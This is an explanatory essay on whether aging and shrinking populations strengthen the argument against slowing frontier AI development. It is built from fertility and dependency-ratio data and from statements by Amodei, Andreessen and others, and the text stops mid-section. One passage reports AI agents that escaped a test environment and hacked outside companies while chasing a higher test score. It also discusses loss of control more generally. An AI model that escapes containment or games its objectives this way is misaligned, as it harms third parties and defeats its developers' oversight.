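# Does Demographic Decline Change the Case for Slowing AI Development?

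## The demographic argument for speed and the risk argument for delay

Demographic decline is the aging, and eventually the shrinking, of a population whose members have too few children to replace themselves. Most countries are aging, and a growing number are shrinking. Meanwhile, a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do much of the work people do at a desk. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves now disagree about whether to slow AI development. Some people argue that any delay does harm, because an aging society is short of workers and needs the extra output that AI could bring. Others argue that the dangers of the most capable systems justify a delay whatever the birth rate.

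A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A slowdown is a deliberate delay, lasting anywhere from weeks to decades, in training or releasing more capable frontier models. A pause is a complete but temporary stop. During either, existing models can continue to spread through firms, hospitals and public services, a process called diffusion.

### Fertility below replacement

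The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with Derek Thompson, the University of Pennsylvania economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explains that the rate must exceed 2 because parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and some girls die before they can become mothers. The threshold is higher where child mortality is high, and it is nearer 2.2 for the world as a whole.

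*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that the world's fertility rate fell from a peak of 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. The United Nations (UN) estimate is slightly higher, at 2.3 in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The same summary reports that the rate is below 2.1 in more than half of all countries and areas. These include India, at 1.98, and China, which together have more than a third of the world's population.

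Demographers disagree about whether world fertility has already fallen below the replacement rate. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that it probably has, for the first time in human history. They studied 236 countries since 1950 and separated a trend common to all of them from the trends specific to each country. The country-specific trends now drive fertility down; 219 of them are negative, and none is leveling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, notes that the UN's central projection puts the fall below replacement two decades away.

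The two camps' fertility figures differ by a fraction of a child per woman, which moves the projected peak of world population by almost three decades. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) reports that in the UN's medium scenario, the population passes 10 billion in 2061, peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declines slightly. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from the UN's estimate of around 30 percent ten years earlier. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

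Recent birth counts favor the earlier date because they have fallen short of the UN's projections. Aris reports a shortfall of about 1.65 million births, or 9.3 percent, across 37 countries with new data. The UN projected 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but there were 230,000. Still, both dates depend on guesses about how many children people will want in the 2040s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they do not know whether fertility will recover. Their best guess is a small rebound, but they add that AI could change the outcome.

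### How low fertility compounds

How fast a population shrinks depends on how far its fertility rate is below 2.1. Fernández-Villaverde, in a comparison that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes at length, contrasts rates of 1.56 and 0.75. At 1.56, each generation is 76 percent the size of the one before, the population falls by about 0.9 percent a year, and roughly 40 percent of it remains after a century. At 0.75, each generation is 37 percent the size of the one before, the population falls by about 3.35 percent a year, and 3.5 percent of it remains after a century.

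The rule behind these numbers is

share left = (fertility rate ÷ replacement rate) ^ (years ÷ length of a generation)

and the figures fit a replacement rate of about 2.05 and a generation of thirty years. A century then holds 3.3 generations. The first fertility rate is only about twice the second, but the ratio compounds 3.3 times, and so the first population ends up about eleven times as large, relative to where it began. Neither case is exotic. The United States is at about 1.57, and South Korea is at around 0.8.

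The calculation assumes no migration, constant birth rates for a hundred years and an age structure that has already settled. Nothing like the second case has happened yet. Moldova, the fastest-depopulating country of this century, has lost roughly 1 percent of its people a year since 2000, according to F&D (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. So the 3.5 percent figure describes where a birth rate leads if it holds for generations, and is of little use for predicting the next twenty years.

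### Aging now, shrinkage later

Populations keep growing for some time after fertility drops below replacement, which demographers call momentum. In an interview with Thompson, Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of a couple with one child. The couple has not replaced itself, but the child still adds one to the population, which falls only when the grandparents die. By his account, the number of children in the world has been falling since around 2012, while the total population keeps rising.

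A society's age mix changes decades before its size does. As of 2024, population had peaked in 63 countries and areas, including China, Germany, Japan and Russia, and the UN expects their combined population to fall 14 percent over thirty years, according to a UN press release in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*. Another 48 will probably peak by 2054. The remaining 126, including India, Nigeria and the United States, should keep growing through at least 2054. Three quarters of people live in countries that have not started to shrink, but many of those countries are aging.

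Smith distinguishes the harm done by an aging population from the harm done by a shrinking one. Aging leaves each worker with more retirees to support, through taxes or within the family. Economists measure this with the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over divided by the number of working age. Aging may also make firms less inventive, though Smith calls that more speculative. Shrinkage lowers total output, which matters to a government that cares about national power. It may also slow growth, because a smaller population leaves less room for specialization and supplies fewer researchers.

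If AI development slowed for a few years starting now, the world's population would be aging during that time but not yet shrinking. Only a slowdown of several decades would last into the period when world population falls, although Japan and China would face population decline much sooner.

### Andreessen's argument and its premises

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He gave a plain version of the demographic case for AI on January 29, 2026, in *Marc Andreessen* (2026), an interview with podcast host Lenny Rachitsky.

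Andreessen says US productivity has grown for fifty years at about half its pace between 1940 and 1970, and about a third of its pace between 1870 and 1940. He also points to what he calls demographic collapse. Many countries, including China, will lose population over the next century, and he expects governments to admit fewer immigrants as well. Without new technology, he argues, the economy would then shrink along with the population, with no new jobs, fields of work or consumer demand. He thinks AI can substitute for the missing people. He says the timing has worked out "miraculously well" because the machines are arriving when countries need them, and he expects the remaining workers to be "at a premium, not at a discount" because people are getting scarcer.

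He uses all this mainly to calm fears of mass unemployment. It is an argument for having AI, and a person could accept every word of it and still want the next model to come out two years later. To make it an argument against a slowdown one has to add premises, and in full it runs like this:

1. Aging lowers living standards, or their growth, below what a society with a stable age structure would enjoy.
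2. AI can offset that loss.
3. Slowing frontier AI forfeits the offset, or a large part of it.
4. What the slowdown forfeits is large enough to weigh against the risk that it reduces.

Andreessen talks about depopulation, but the opening premise is about aging because that makes the argument stronger. If an economy shrinks exactly as fast as its population, the average person is as well off as before. Aging puts pressure on living standards because the number of workers falls faster than the number of people who live off their work. Economists dispute even this stronger version. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that places with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, a result that Smith doubts.

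As for the second premise, AI can do some of the work that retiring people used to do, but it is unclear which work and how soon. Andreessen himself expects the change to be gradual. He argues that licenses, unions and bureaucracy restrict AI's use in large parts of the economy. A chatbot may already be a better doctor than the average doctor, for example, but it cannot get a license or write a prescription. According to the summary of *Beyond P(doom)*, a June conversation about American industrial policy, many of the largest barriers to AI's benefits are institutional, especially regulation and infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

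That view is hard to reconcile with the third premise. If medical licensing and hospital procurement already limit what existing models can do for an aging country, then getting a better model a year late does the country less harm than it seems. The remedy would be faster adoption of existing models, which a slowdown at the frontier would still allow. But some of the work an old society needs most, such as lifting and washing people, may require much more capable machines than today's. Slowing development also delays the benefit rather than eliminating it, so a one-year slowdown takes away about one year of the offset, unless something irreversible happens in that year.

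The fourth premise compares the losses from slowing AI development with the danger the slowdown removes. Judging it requires estimates of both, which a vivid picture of an empty South Korea does not provide.

### The case for slowing

One danger is that people can misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. Another is that a model can be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a misaligned model is capable enough, people may no longer be able to correct it or shut it down. In the worst case, this loss of control ends in human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Philosophers call the chance of such an outcome existential risk.

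One of the people making this case is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks, and adds that commercial competition makes them worse. He had long believed that investment in safety would be enough, but by then he had concluded that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities so that the work of preventing harm "has time to keep up."

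Amodei's reason is speed. He writes that AI has advanced extremely fast since about the summer of 2026 and that AI models now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He treats this process as a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters training data, which Anthropic and others have had them do for years. At the other end, each model would build the next without any person taking part or understanding the result. No system can do this yet, but Amodei thinks one may be able to soon. As developers get closer to that end, they have less time between models, but the time people need to test each model does not shrink as much.

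In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on choices: how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it to see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. All of this takes researchers time. In the September essay, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a different reason for slowing down. He told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI so that society can "harden around" new levels of capability.

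Not everyone on this side thinks a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The disagreement is about how hard alignment research is. An extra year would help a lot if alignment mostly requires careful engineering, but it may change little if researchers still lack the basic ideas. In that case, the argument for slowing becomes an argument for a much longer slowdown, with much greater drawbacks.

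The companies' own disclosures in 2026 show that present methods fall short. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that some of its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The developers had set this trivial goal themselves, which fits what the theory of misalignment predicts. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and OpenAI temporarily paused its own training.

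In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at that time, and the company postponed training them for that reason. He added that no incident had prompted the decision. One breakout and one unmet standard are hard to reconcile with the view that developers already know how to keep capable agents within bounds, though they are too little evidence to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

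### Rivals, and the need for strong models

The most common objection to a slowdown is that others would carry on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay in which he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped alone for a year would lose its place to whichever competitor cared least about the danger. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to be the only one, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

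A law could solve this among American companies, since it would bind all of them at once, and Amodei proposes one. With China, he wants to maintain export controls and seek coordination on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes and agrees with the reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the lead is far too small for the slowdown that safety requires. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing regardless, American developers should resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

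Amodei's answer holds for a slowdown no longer than the US lead over China, which is some months and perhaps a year. A longer slowdown depends on an agreement with China. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of a joint slowdown. Demography may make an agreement harder to reach. China's population has already peaked and its fertility is far below replacement, so if aging does make delay more harmful, Chinese leaders have at least as much reason as American leaders to refuse a slowdown.

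A second objection, from within the safety field, is that slowing AI development would also slow the work of making it safe. Researchers need strong models to study their faults, and these models may turn out to be the best safety researchers available. Amodei similarly writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly.

Whether a slowdown holds back safety research depends partly on its design. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's pledge to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. The pledge covers only work meant to make future models more capable, so safety researchers can use the model from the first day. A halt to all training would limit them to the models that exist now, though these are so poorly understood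 that there is still a lot to study. Lifland also doubts the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which he calls "nebulous," and he takes them into account when he concludes that a year or two will not be enough.

### How long a slowdown

People who favor a slowdown mean very different things by it. The mildest version is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company describes as an experiment. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). At the same time, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

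The legislation Amodei has in mind would require a longer wait. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period substantially.

A measure can cause a delay much shorter or longer than the measure itself. Lifland's group used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay from each measure. The table gives the median estimates, which are very uncertain.

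| Measure | Length | Estimated delay in AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks, once | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic's wait, if kept up for every new model | 14 days each time | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days each time | About 2 months until AI does all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

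The six weeks shrink to a few days because the company's other research continues. The waiting periods have more effect because they recur with every model, but each one delays progress by less than its full length, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate delays to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they share a model. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's measures would not provide the extra year or two he says would help.

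The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" does not specify how long any slowdown should last. Its signers, who work at companies that build frontier models, asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter appeared on July 28, 2026 with 1,134 names (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*), and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI may at some point speed up its own development so much that the world will need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments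 that have not laid the groundwork by then will be unable to coordinate, or will have to do so by much worse means.

Other proposals go beyond the letter and would slow or stop AI development for years. Lifland's joint slowdown with China is one. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, goes further and compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere close. He writes that Amodei's measures amount to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop the car. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, set in international law and with no fixed end date.

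The demographic argument is stronger against long delays than short ones. A country does not age noticeably in four months, and any loss from getting stronger AI four months late is a one-time loss. Under a ban of several decades, today's workers would retire and East Asian populations would shrink considerably before stronger AI arrived.

### What aging adds to the cost of delay

If more capable AI arrives later, people lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Much of this loss would occur whatever the birth rate. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, a slowdown will lead to more deaths like that one, even in a society with many young families. The same delay would lead to more deaths in an older population because it has more patients at any given time, but only those additional deaths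 are an effect of aging.

The test, then, is a subtraction:

demographic part of the cost of delay = cost of the delay in an aging society − cost of the same delay in a society with a stable age structure

This test is hard to pass. Suppose a new model would raise output per worker by 10 percent. Income per person would also rise by 10 percent in both a young country and an old one, as long as the share of people at work in each stays the same. Fewer people work in the old country and incomes start lower, but a year's delay would still cost both countries the same fraction of a year's income. The demographic part is large only if the old country also differs in some other way. Its people may need the money more, its government may be nearer to a debt crisis, or AI may be able to fill jobs there that would otherwise stay empty.

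## Dependency ratios and living standards

How much lower incomes start in an old country depends on the support ratio, the number of workers divided by the total population. An identity connects the two:

income per person = output per worker × support ratio

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year and half of all people work. Income per person is $50,000. If the share of people at work, called the support ratio, falls to 45 percent and output per worker stays the same, income per person falls to $45,000. Population decline alone does not change the support ratio. For small changes, the growth rates add, so if output per worker grows by 1 percent a year and the support ratio falls by 0.3 percent a year, income per person grows by about 0.7 percent a year.

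### How fast countries are aging

Most forecasts use the old-age dependency ratio instead of the support ratio because demographers can project people's ages fairly well, but nobody knows who will have a job in 2054. The table shows this ratio as the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 20 to 64. The figures come from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, which uses the UN's medium scenario. The OECD is a group of 38 mostly rich countries.

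| | 2024 | 2054 | 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 43 | 53 |
| China | 23 | 64 | 116 |
| Italy | 42 | 77 | 80 |
| Japan | 55 | 80 | 82 |
| South Korea | 29 | 85 | 122 |
| OECD average | 33 | 55 | 68 |

In thirty years the population of the United States will be about as old as Italy's is now. South Korea's was the tenth-youngest in the OECD in 2024 and would be the oldest by 2084.

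The average in the table counts every member country equally. A chapter on aging in the OECD's *Employment Outlook* (Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues, 2025) gives larger countries more weight and finds a rise from 31 in 2023 to 52 in 2060. Some forecasters count people as working age from 15, which lowers every ratio. *‘The labor force is close to stalling out’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports UN projections on that basis of about 38 for the United States and 76 for South Korea in 2050.

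Most of the people who will be over 20 in 2054 are already alive, so the middle column is fairly reliable. The last column depends on future births, which UN forecasters have overestimated for decades. According to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*, in 1994 they expected the average OECD fertility rate to be 2.01 in 2025. Their latest estimate is 1.46.

For a slowdown of a few years, the next decade matters more than 2084. Acemoglu (2026), in *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*, also starts working age at 15. By 2035, the US ratio rises from about 29 to 34, Italy's from 39 to 50 and China's from 21 to almost 34.

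### The size of the drag

In a population of 100 people of working age, 35 children and 33 old people, 59.5 percent are of working age. If 35 years later there are 52 old people, roughly what the OECD expects for 2060, and the other two numbers have not changed, the working-age share is 53.5 percent. That is a fall of about 10 percent, or 0.3 percent a year. If the same fraction of working-age people have jobs as before, and nobody else works, the support ratio falls just as fast. Aging then takes 0.3 percentage points a year off the growth of income per person.

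Ordinary productivity growth is larger than this by varying amounts. The next table applies the example to three rates of growth in output per worker.

| Growth in output per worker | Rise in income per person after 35 years, stable age structure | Rise with aging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent a year | 28 percent | 15 percent |
| 1.0 percent a year | 42 percent | 27 percent |
| 1.6 percent a year | 74 percent | 57 percent |

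The lowest rate is about the OECD area's rate between 2006 and 2019. The highest is the rate the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension program, projected in 2024 for the following quarter century. People end up richer than today in every row, but aging takes away almost half of the improvement at the lowest rate and less than a quarter of it at the highest.

The United States recently experienced a drag of this size. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds Introduction* (2026) cites official figures showing that the working-age share fell from 60 percent in 2016 to 58 percent in 2024, or roughly 0.4 percent a year.

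South Korea's case is much worse. If there are still 35 children for every 100 people of working age, a rise from 29.3 to 84.5 old people per 100 would cut the working-age share of the population by 25 percent between 2024 and 2054. Output per worker would have to grow by about 1 percent a year just to keep income per person constant. If it grew by 0.7 percent a year, Koreans would be 8 percent poorer in 2054 than in 2024. With such a low birth rate, though, the number of children will fall too. If it drops from 35 to 20 per 100, the growth needed is about 0.7 percent a year. South Korea's productivity has also grown quickly. Bassanini and colleagues expect its growth in income per person to slow by at least one percentage point and still exceed 1 percent a year.

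### What the ratio gets wrong

Both examples assume that people work until they turn 65 and then stop. Across the OECD, about a quarter of people aged 65 to 69 have jobs, and about a third of those aged 55 to 64 do not. In South Korea, 57 percent of people aged 65 to 69 were working in 2024, according to the OECD.

The old-age ratio also leaves out children. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025), Adair Turner, who chaired a commission on British pensions in the 2000s, points out that low fertility reduces the number of children to support while the number of retirees rises. The economist Dean Baker counts both groups in CEPR's *Productivity Growth and the Scary Stories About Rising Retiree to Worker Ratios* (2024). He reports that the United States had 73 dependents for every 100 people of working age in 2024 and is projected to have 82 in 2050, fewer than the 95 it had in 1965,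 when the baby boomers were children.

Having fewer children to support brings only temporary relief, because it means fewer workers in twenty years. In China the relief may last for decades. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, quotes the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz, who compared Chinese fertility rates of 0.8 and 1.7 children per woman. Total dependency stays lower at 0.8 until around 2050. When they also allowed for better education and changes in who works, they found no major increase in the burden before 2070. That result depends on later generations being much more productive than the people they replace, which is plausible in China and less so in Italy.

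Health at a given age improves as well. In *The Myth of the Aging Society*, Scott (2018) criticizes economists for defining old age by chronological age. Bassanini and colleagues report that a 60-year-old in the OECD could expect 23 more years of life in 2021, 17.3 of them in full health. Life expectancy at 60 had risen by 1.7 years since 2000, with 70 percent of the gain in full health and the rest, about half a year, in poorer health. So the average 67-year-old is healthier than before, but people also spend slightly longer in poor health, which is why Scott and Piot (2025), in *The Longevity Dividend*, warn that healthy life expectancy is rising more slowly than life expectancy.

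If people live longer, they can retire later. Turner's commission found that about half of the apparent rise in Britain's dependency ratio disappears if retirement ages go up enough to keep the share of adult life spent in retirement roughly constant. Governments plan smaller increases. Across the OECD, the normal retirement age for men will rise from 64.7 for those retiring in 2024 to 66.4 for those who started work that year. Over those four decades, life expectancy at 65 should rise by almost four years.

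The support ratio avoids most of these problems. Bassanini and colleagues project it by combining the UN's population figures with employment rates for each age and sex. By 2060 the old-age dependency ratio in the OECD area rises by two thirds, but the share of all people who have a job falls only from 48.1 percent to 46.2 percent. That is a drag of 0.1 percentage points a year, a third of the drag in the worked example.

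Part of the reason is that younger generations are more likely to have jobs at any given age than the generations they replace. Without that difference, the share would fall by 3.5 points instead of 1.9, and the drag would be about 0.2. The higher figure is the better estimate of the effect of aging, because younger generations would also work more if the age structure were stable.

The OECD's best-known number is larger than either. Bassanini and colleagues project that growth in income per person will fall from 1.0 percent a year in 2006–19 to an average of 0.6 percent in 2024–60. This would leave income in 2060 14 percent lower than if labor kept contributing to growth as it used to. Three quarters of the slowdown comes from losing the boost that growth got from 2006 to 2019, when the share of people with jobs was rising. That rise added 0.3 points a year to growth, while changes in the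 share are projected to subtract 0.1 from now on. A country with a stable age structure would eventually lose the boost too, since the share of people with jobs cannot rise forever. At least for the OECD as a whole, 0.2 points a year is therefore a better guide to the effect of aging than 0.4.

### The argument that productivity will cover the cost

Baker, Turner and Andrew Scott, an economist who studies longevity, all think rich countries can bear rising dependency ratios. In *Aging Populations and Great Power Politics*, Baker (2023) tests this on 2010 to 2025, when American baby boomers were retiring fastest and the old-age dependency ratio rose from 22 to about 33. He assumes that productivity grows by only 1 percent a year, which he says is slower than in any 15-year period in US history, and that the government taxes workers so that each old person can consume 70 percent as much as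 a person of working age. Under these assumptions, workers and retirees both still end up 8.9 percent better off.

In his calculation in the CEPR piece, the number of workers for each Social Security beneficiary falls from 2.7 to 2.2 by 2050. To keep retirees' incomes at about 70 percent of workers' after-tax pay, the tax on wages must rise from 20 percent to 25 percent. If productivity grows 1.6 percent a year and wages keep pace, workers in 2050 take home 42 percent more than workers in 2024, despite the higher tax.

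Turner estimates that the share of hours after age 15 that people spend working has fallen by at least 60 percent since 1800, while income per person in advanced economies has risen fifteenfold. In his view, a rising dependency ratio is a problem only if productivity growth stops.

Baker's arithmetic is sound, but he compares the future with the present, not with the same future without aging. In his 2010–2025 example, incomes would have risen by 16 percent if the age structure had not changed, so aging reduced that gain by almost half. The increase he reports in total dependency by 2050, from 73 to 82, would make income per person about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise be, which reduces annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Americans could reasonably consider this loss manageable and still want to avoid it.

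Baker relies on productivity growth that is ordinary by historical standards. Turner expects AI to speed up that growth, but Baker's calculations don't depend on a speedup, so a slowdown in frontier AI would not undermine them unless it also stopped ordinary productivity growth.

Baker and Turner also think it makes no sense to fear a shortage of workers and a shortage of jobs at the same time. Baker (2026), in *It’s Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, complains that newspapers print both warnings without noticing the conflict. He has a point about the economy as a whole, but a country can have too many copywriters and too few nurses. An OECD editorial notes that jobs were going unfilled in 2025 even as people were losing work, and that one in four service firms in the euro area said a labor shortage was limiting their output.

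### Where the argument is weaker

The optimists make exceptions for the countries that are aging fastest. Turner defends fertility rates between 1.5 and 2 but concedes that East Asia's much lower rates will cause serious difficulties if they last. In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Scott told Straus that China's birth rate will fall further than any in the past seventy years of data, and that he suspects its economy will suffer. His view is hard to reconcile with Marois and Lutz's projection for China, and no precedent exists to settle the disagreement.

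Ageing also lowers average productivity growth by moving more of the workforce into care. Old people need more nursing and help at home, and productivity in this work grows slowly because a carer can wash and dress only so many people in a morning. Suppose output per worker grows by 1.6 percent a year everywhere else and not at all in care. With 15 percent of the economy in care, average growth is about 1.4 percent, and with 25 percent it is 1.2 percent. The loss of about 0.2 points is as large as the drag from the support ratio. These shares are illustrative, but they show why one cannot assume that an older economy will match a younger one's productivity growth.

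Turner replies that machines can do some of this work. He cites a 2017 estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute that existing technology could automate 36 percent of the hours worked in US health care and social assistance. He also says robots are still bad at loading a dishwasher, so lifting and washing people may take longer to automate.

Pensions and health care for older people will also take a growing share of national income, so living standards for everyone else may rise more slowly than income per person.

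### Workers from other sources

Countries can raise the support ratio without AI. Bassanini and colleagues simulated several ways to do this by 2060. The gains in the table below are for the OECD area unless marked otherwise.

| Change | Gain in annual growth of income per person |
|---|---|
| Older people leave work as slowly as in the best tenth of OECD countries | About 0.2 percentage points |
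| Women are as likely as men to have a job, at every age | 0.2 points |
| Employed women work as many paid hours as men | 0.16 points |
| Net immigration reaches 0.61 percent of the population a year, compared with none | 0.13 points in the median country |

Excluding the change in hours, two thirds of these gains would raise growth from 0.6 percent a year to 0.9 percent, recovering 70 percent of the projected loss. Scott and Piot report that people over 50 accounted for 90 percent of Europe's employment growth over the past decade, or 17 million workers, so part of the change is already happening.

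The rest would be hard to achieve. The employment rate of working-age women would have to rise from 67 percent to almost 82 percent, and women already do about twice as much unpaid housework and care as men. Employment among people over 60 would have to rise by about 10 percentage points more than it otherwise would. Raising the official retirement age helps the government's budget, but Scott and Piot argue that it does little to help people stay in work if they are ill or no employer wants them. Britons diagnosed with cardiovascular disease at 50 are 11 times more likely to leave employment. Better health could therefore bring large economic gains. *4 ways to retain older workers and boost the global economy* (Kantaria, 2026) cites Scott's estimate that halving the drop in employment between ages 50 and 65 would raise British GDP by 4 percent.

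Immigration helps less than people on either side of the debate tend to assume. The gain in the table is relative to a scenario with no migration, whereas the UN's projections already include some. To achieve that gain, the median country would need net immigration well above the recent rate of 0.46 percent a year, which was already historically high, and voters may not accept that. Bassanini and colleagues also simulated the higher flows one country at a time, without subtracting the migrants from the workforces of the countries they leave.

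More births would not help in time. Even if fertility returned to the replacement rate by 2035, the additional children would mostly be dependents until the mid-2050s.

The potential gains vary widely between countries. In France, Italy and Spain, keeping older people in work as long as the best-performing countries do would offset the whole projected slowdown. Japan and South Korea would gain less than 0.05 points a year, because their older people already work. South Korea is the only OECD country where all the changes together (again leaving out hours) would not stop the share of people with jobs from falling.

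Each worker a country finds through these alternatives is one fewer that AI has to replace. If the OECD area made two thirds of the changes, AI would have to add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth to close the remaining gap, instead of 0.4. None of the changes requires a better frontier model, so governments could make them during a slowdown in AI development.

Closing the employment gap between men and women would raise incomes in a young country too, as would AI. Later retirement is a more specific response to aging because it has a larger effect when more people are in their sixties. That makes it the most direct substitute for AI in Italy or France, where a government that says it cannot wait for AI could still make more use of it. South Korea has already made most of the gains available from later retirement, so it has a stronger case for needing AI soon.

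## Pensions, health care and public debt

An aging country can keep getting richer while its government goes further into debt. Governments in rich countries pay for most pensions and much of the medical care of old people, and they raise most of their revenue from workers. Aging increases the spending and limits the revenue. It also slows economic growth, which makes existing debt harder to manage. If aging is pushing governments toward a crisis that AI could prevent, then slowing AI development would harm an aging society in a way that it wouldn't harm a young one.

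### How aging reaches the budget

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means that this year's workers pay for this year's pensions. The tax on wages that balances such a system is

tax rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

If a pension is worth 40 percent of the average wage, the tax needed to fund it is about 13 percent of wages with three workers for each pensioner, and 20 percent with two. The old-age dependency ratio is a rough proxy for the number of pensioners per worker. On the OECD's figures, keeping pensions at the same fraction of wages from 2024 to 2054 would mean raising the tax rate by about 40 percent in the United States, 45 percent in Japan and 83 percent in Italy, and almost tripling it in South Korea. A government can avoid this by paying smaller pensions, getting people to retire later, or borrowing.

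The most detailed official forecasts are for the United States, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). According to CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), there are 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for every person aged 65 or over, and by 2056 there will be 2.2. It projects that deaths will exceed births from 2030, after which only immigration will keep the population growing, until growth stops in 2056. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) projects that deaths will overtake births a few years later, in the mid-2030s. The exact year hardly matters for the budget, since a child born in 2030 will not pay much income tax before 2050.

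### The debt equation

Economists compare a government's debt with the country's annual output, its gross domestic product (GDP). This debt ratio changes each year by approximately

change in debt ratio = primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

The primary deficit is government spending excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP. The interest rate is the average rate on the debt, and growth includes inflation.

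Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on The Federal Budget Outlook*, supply US numbers based on CBO's projections. In 2056 the primary deficit is 2.2 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 0.63 percentage points above the growth rate, and the year begins with debt at about 172 percent of GDP:

2.2 + 0.63 × 1.72 = 3.3

So the debt ratio rises by about 3 points, to 175 percent of GDP. In 2026 the primary deficit is larger, at 2.6 percent of GDP, but debt rises only from 99 to 101 percent because the economy's growth rate is still higher than the interest rate on the debt. CBO expects the interest rate to exceed the growth rate in 2031. From then on, the debt ratio would rise even if the government balanced its primary budget.

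Aging affects the primary deficit through pensions and health care, and it affects economic growth through the number of workers. Auerbach and Gale cite CBO's estimate that if the labor force grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected for ten years, debt will be 1.2 percent of GDP higher. The same shortfall in productivity growth adds 2.5 percent of GDP.

### Where the projected debt comes from

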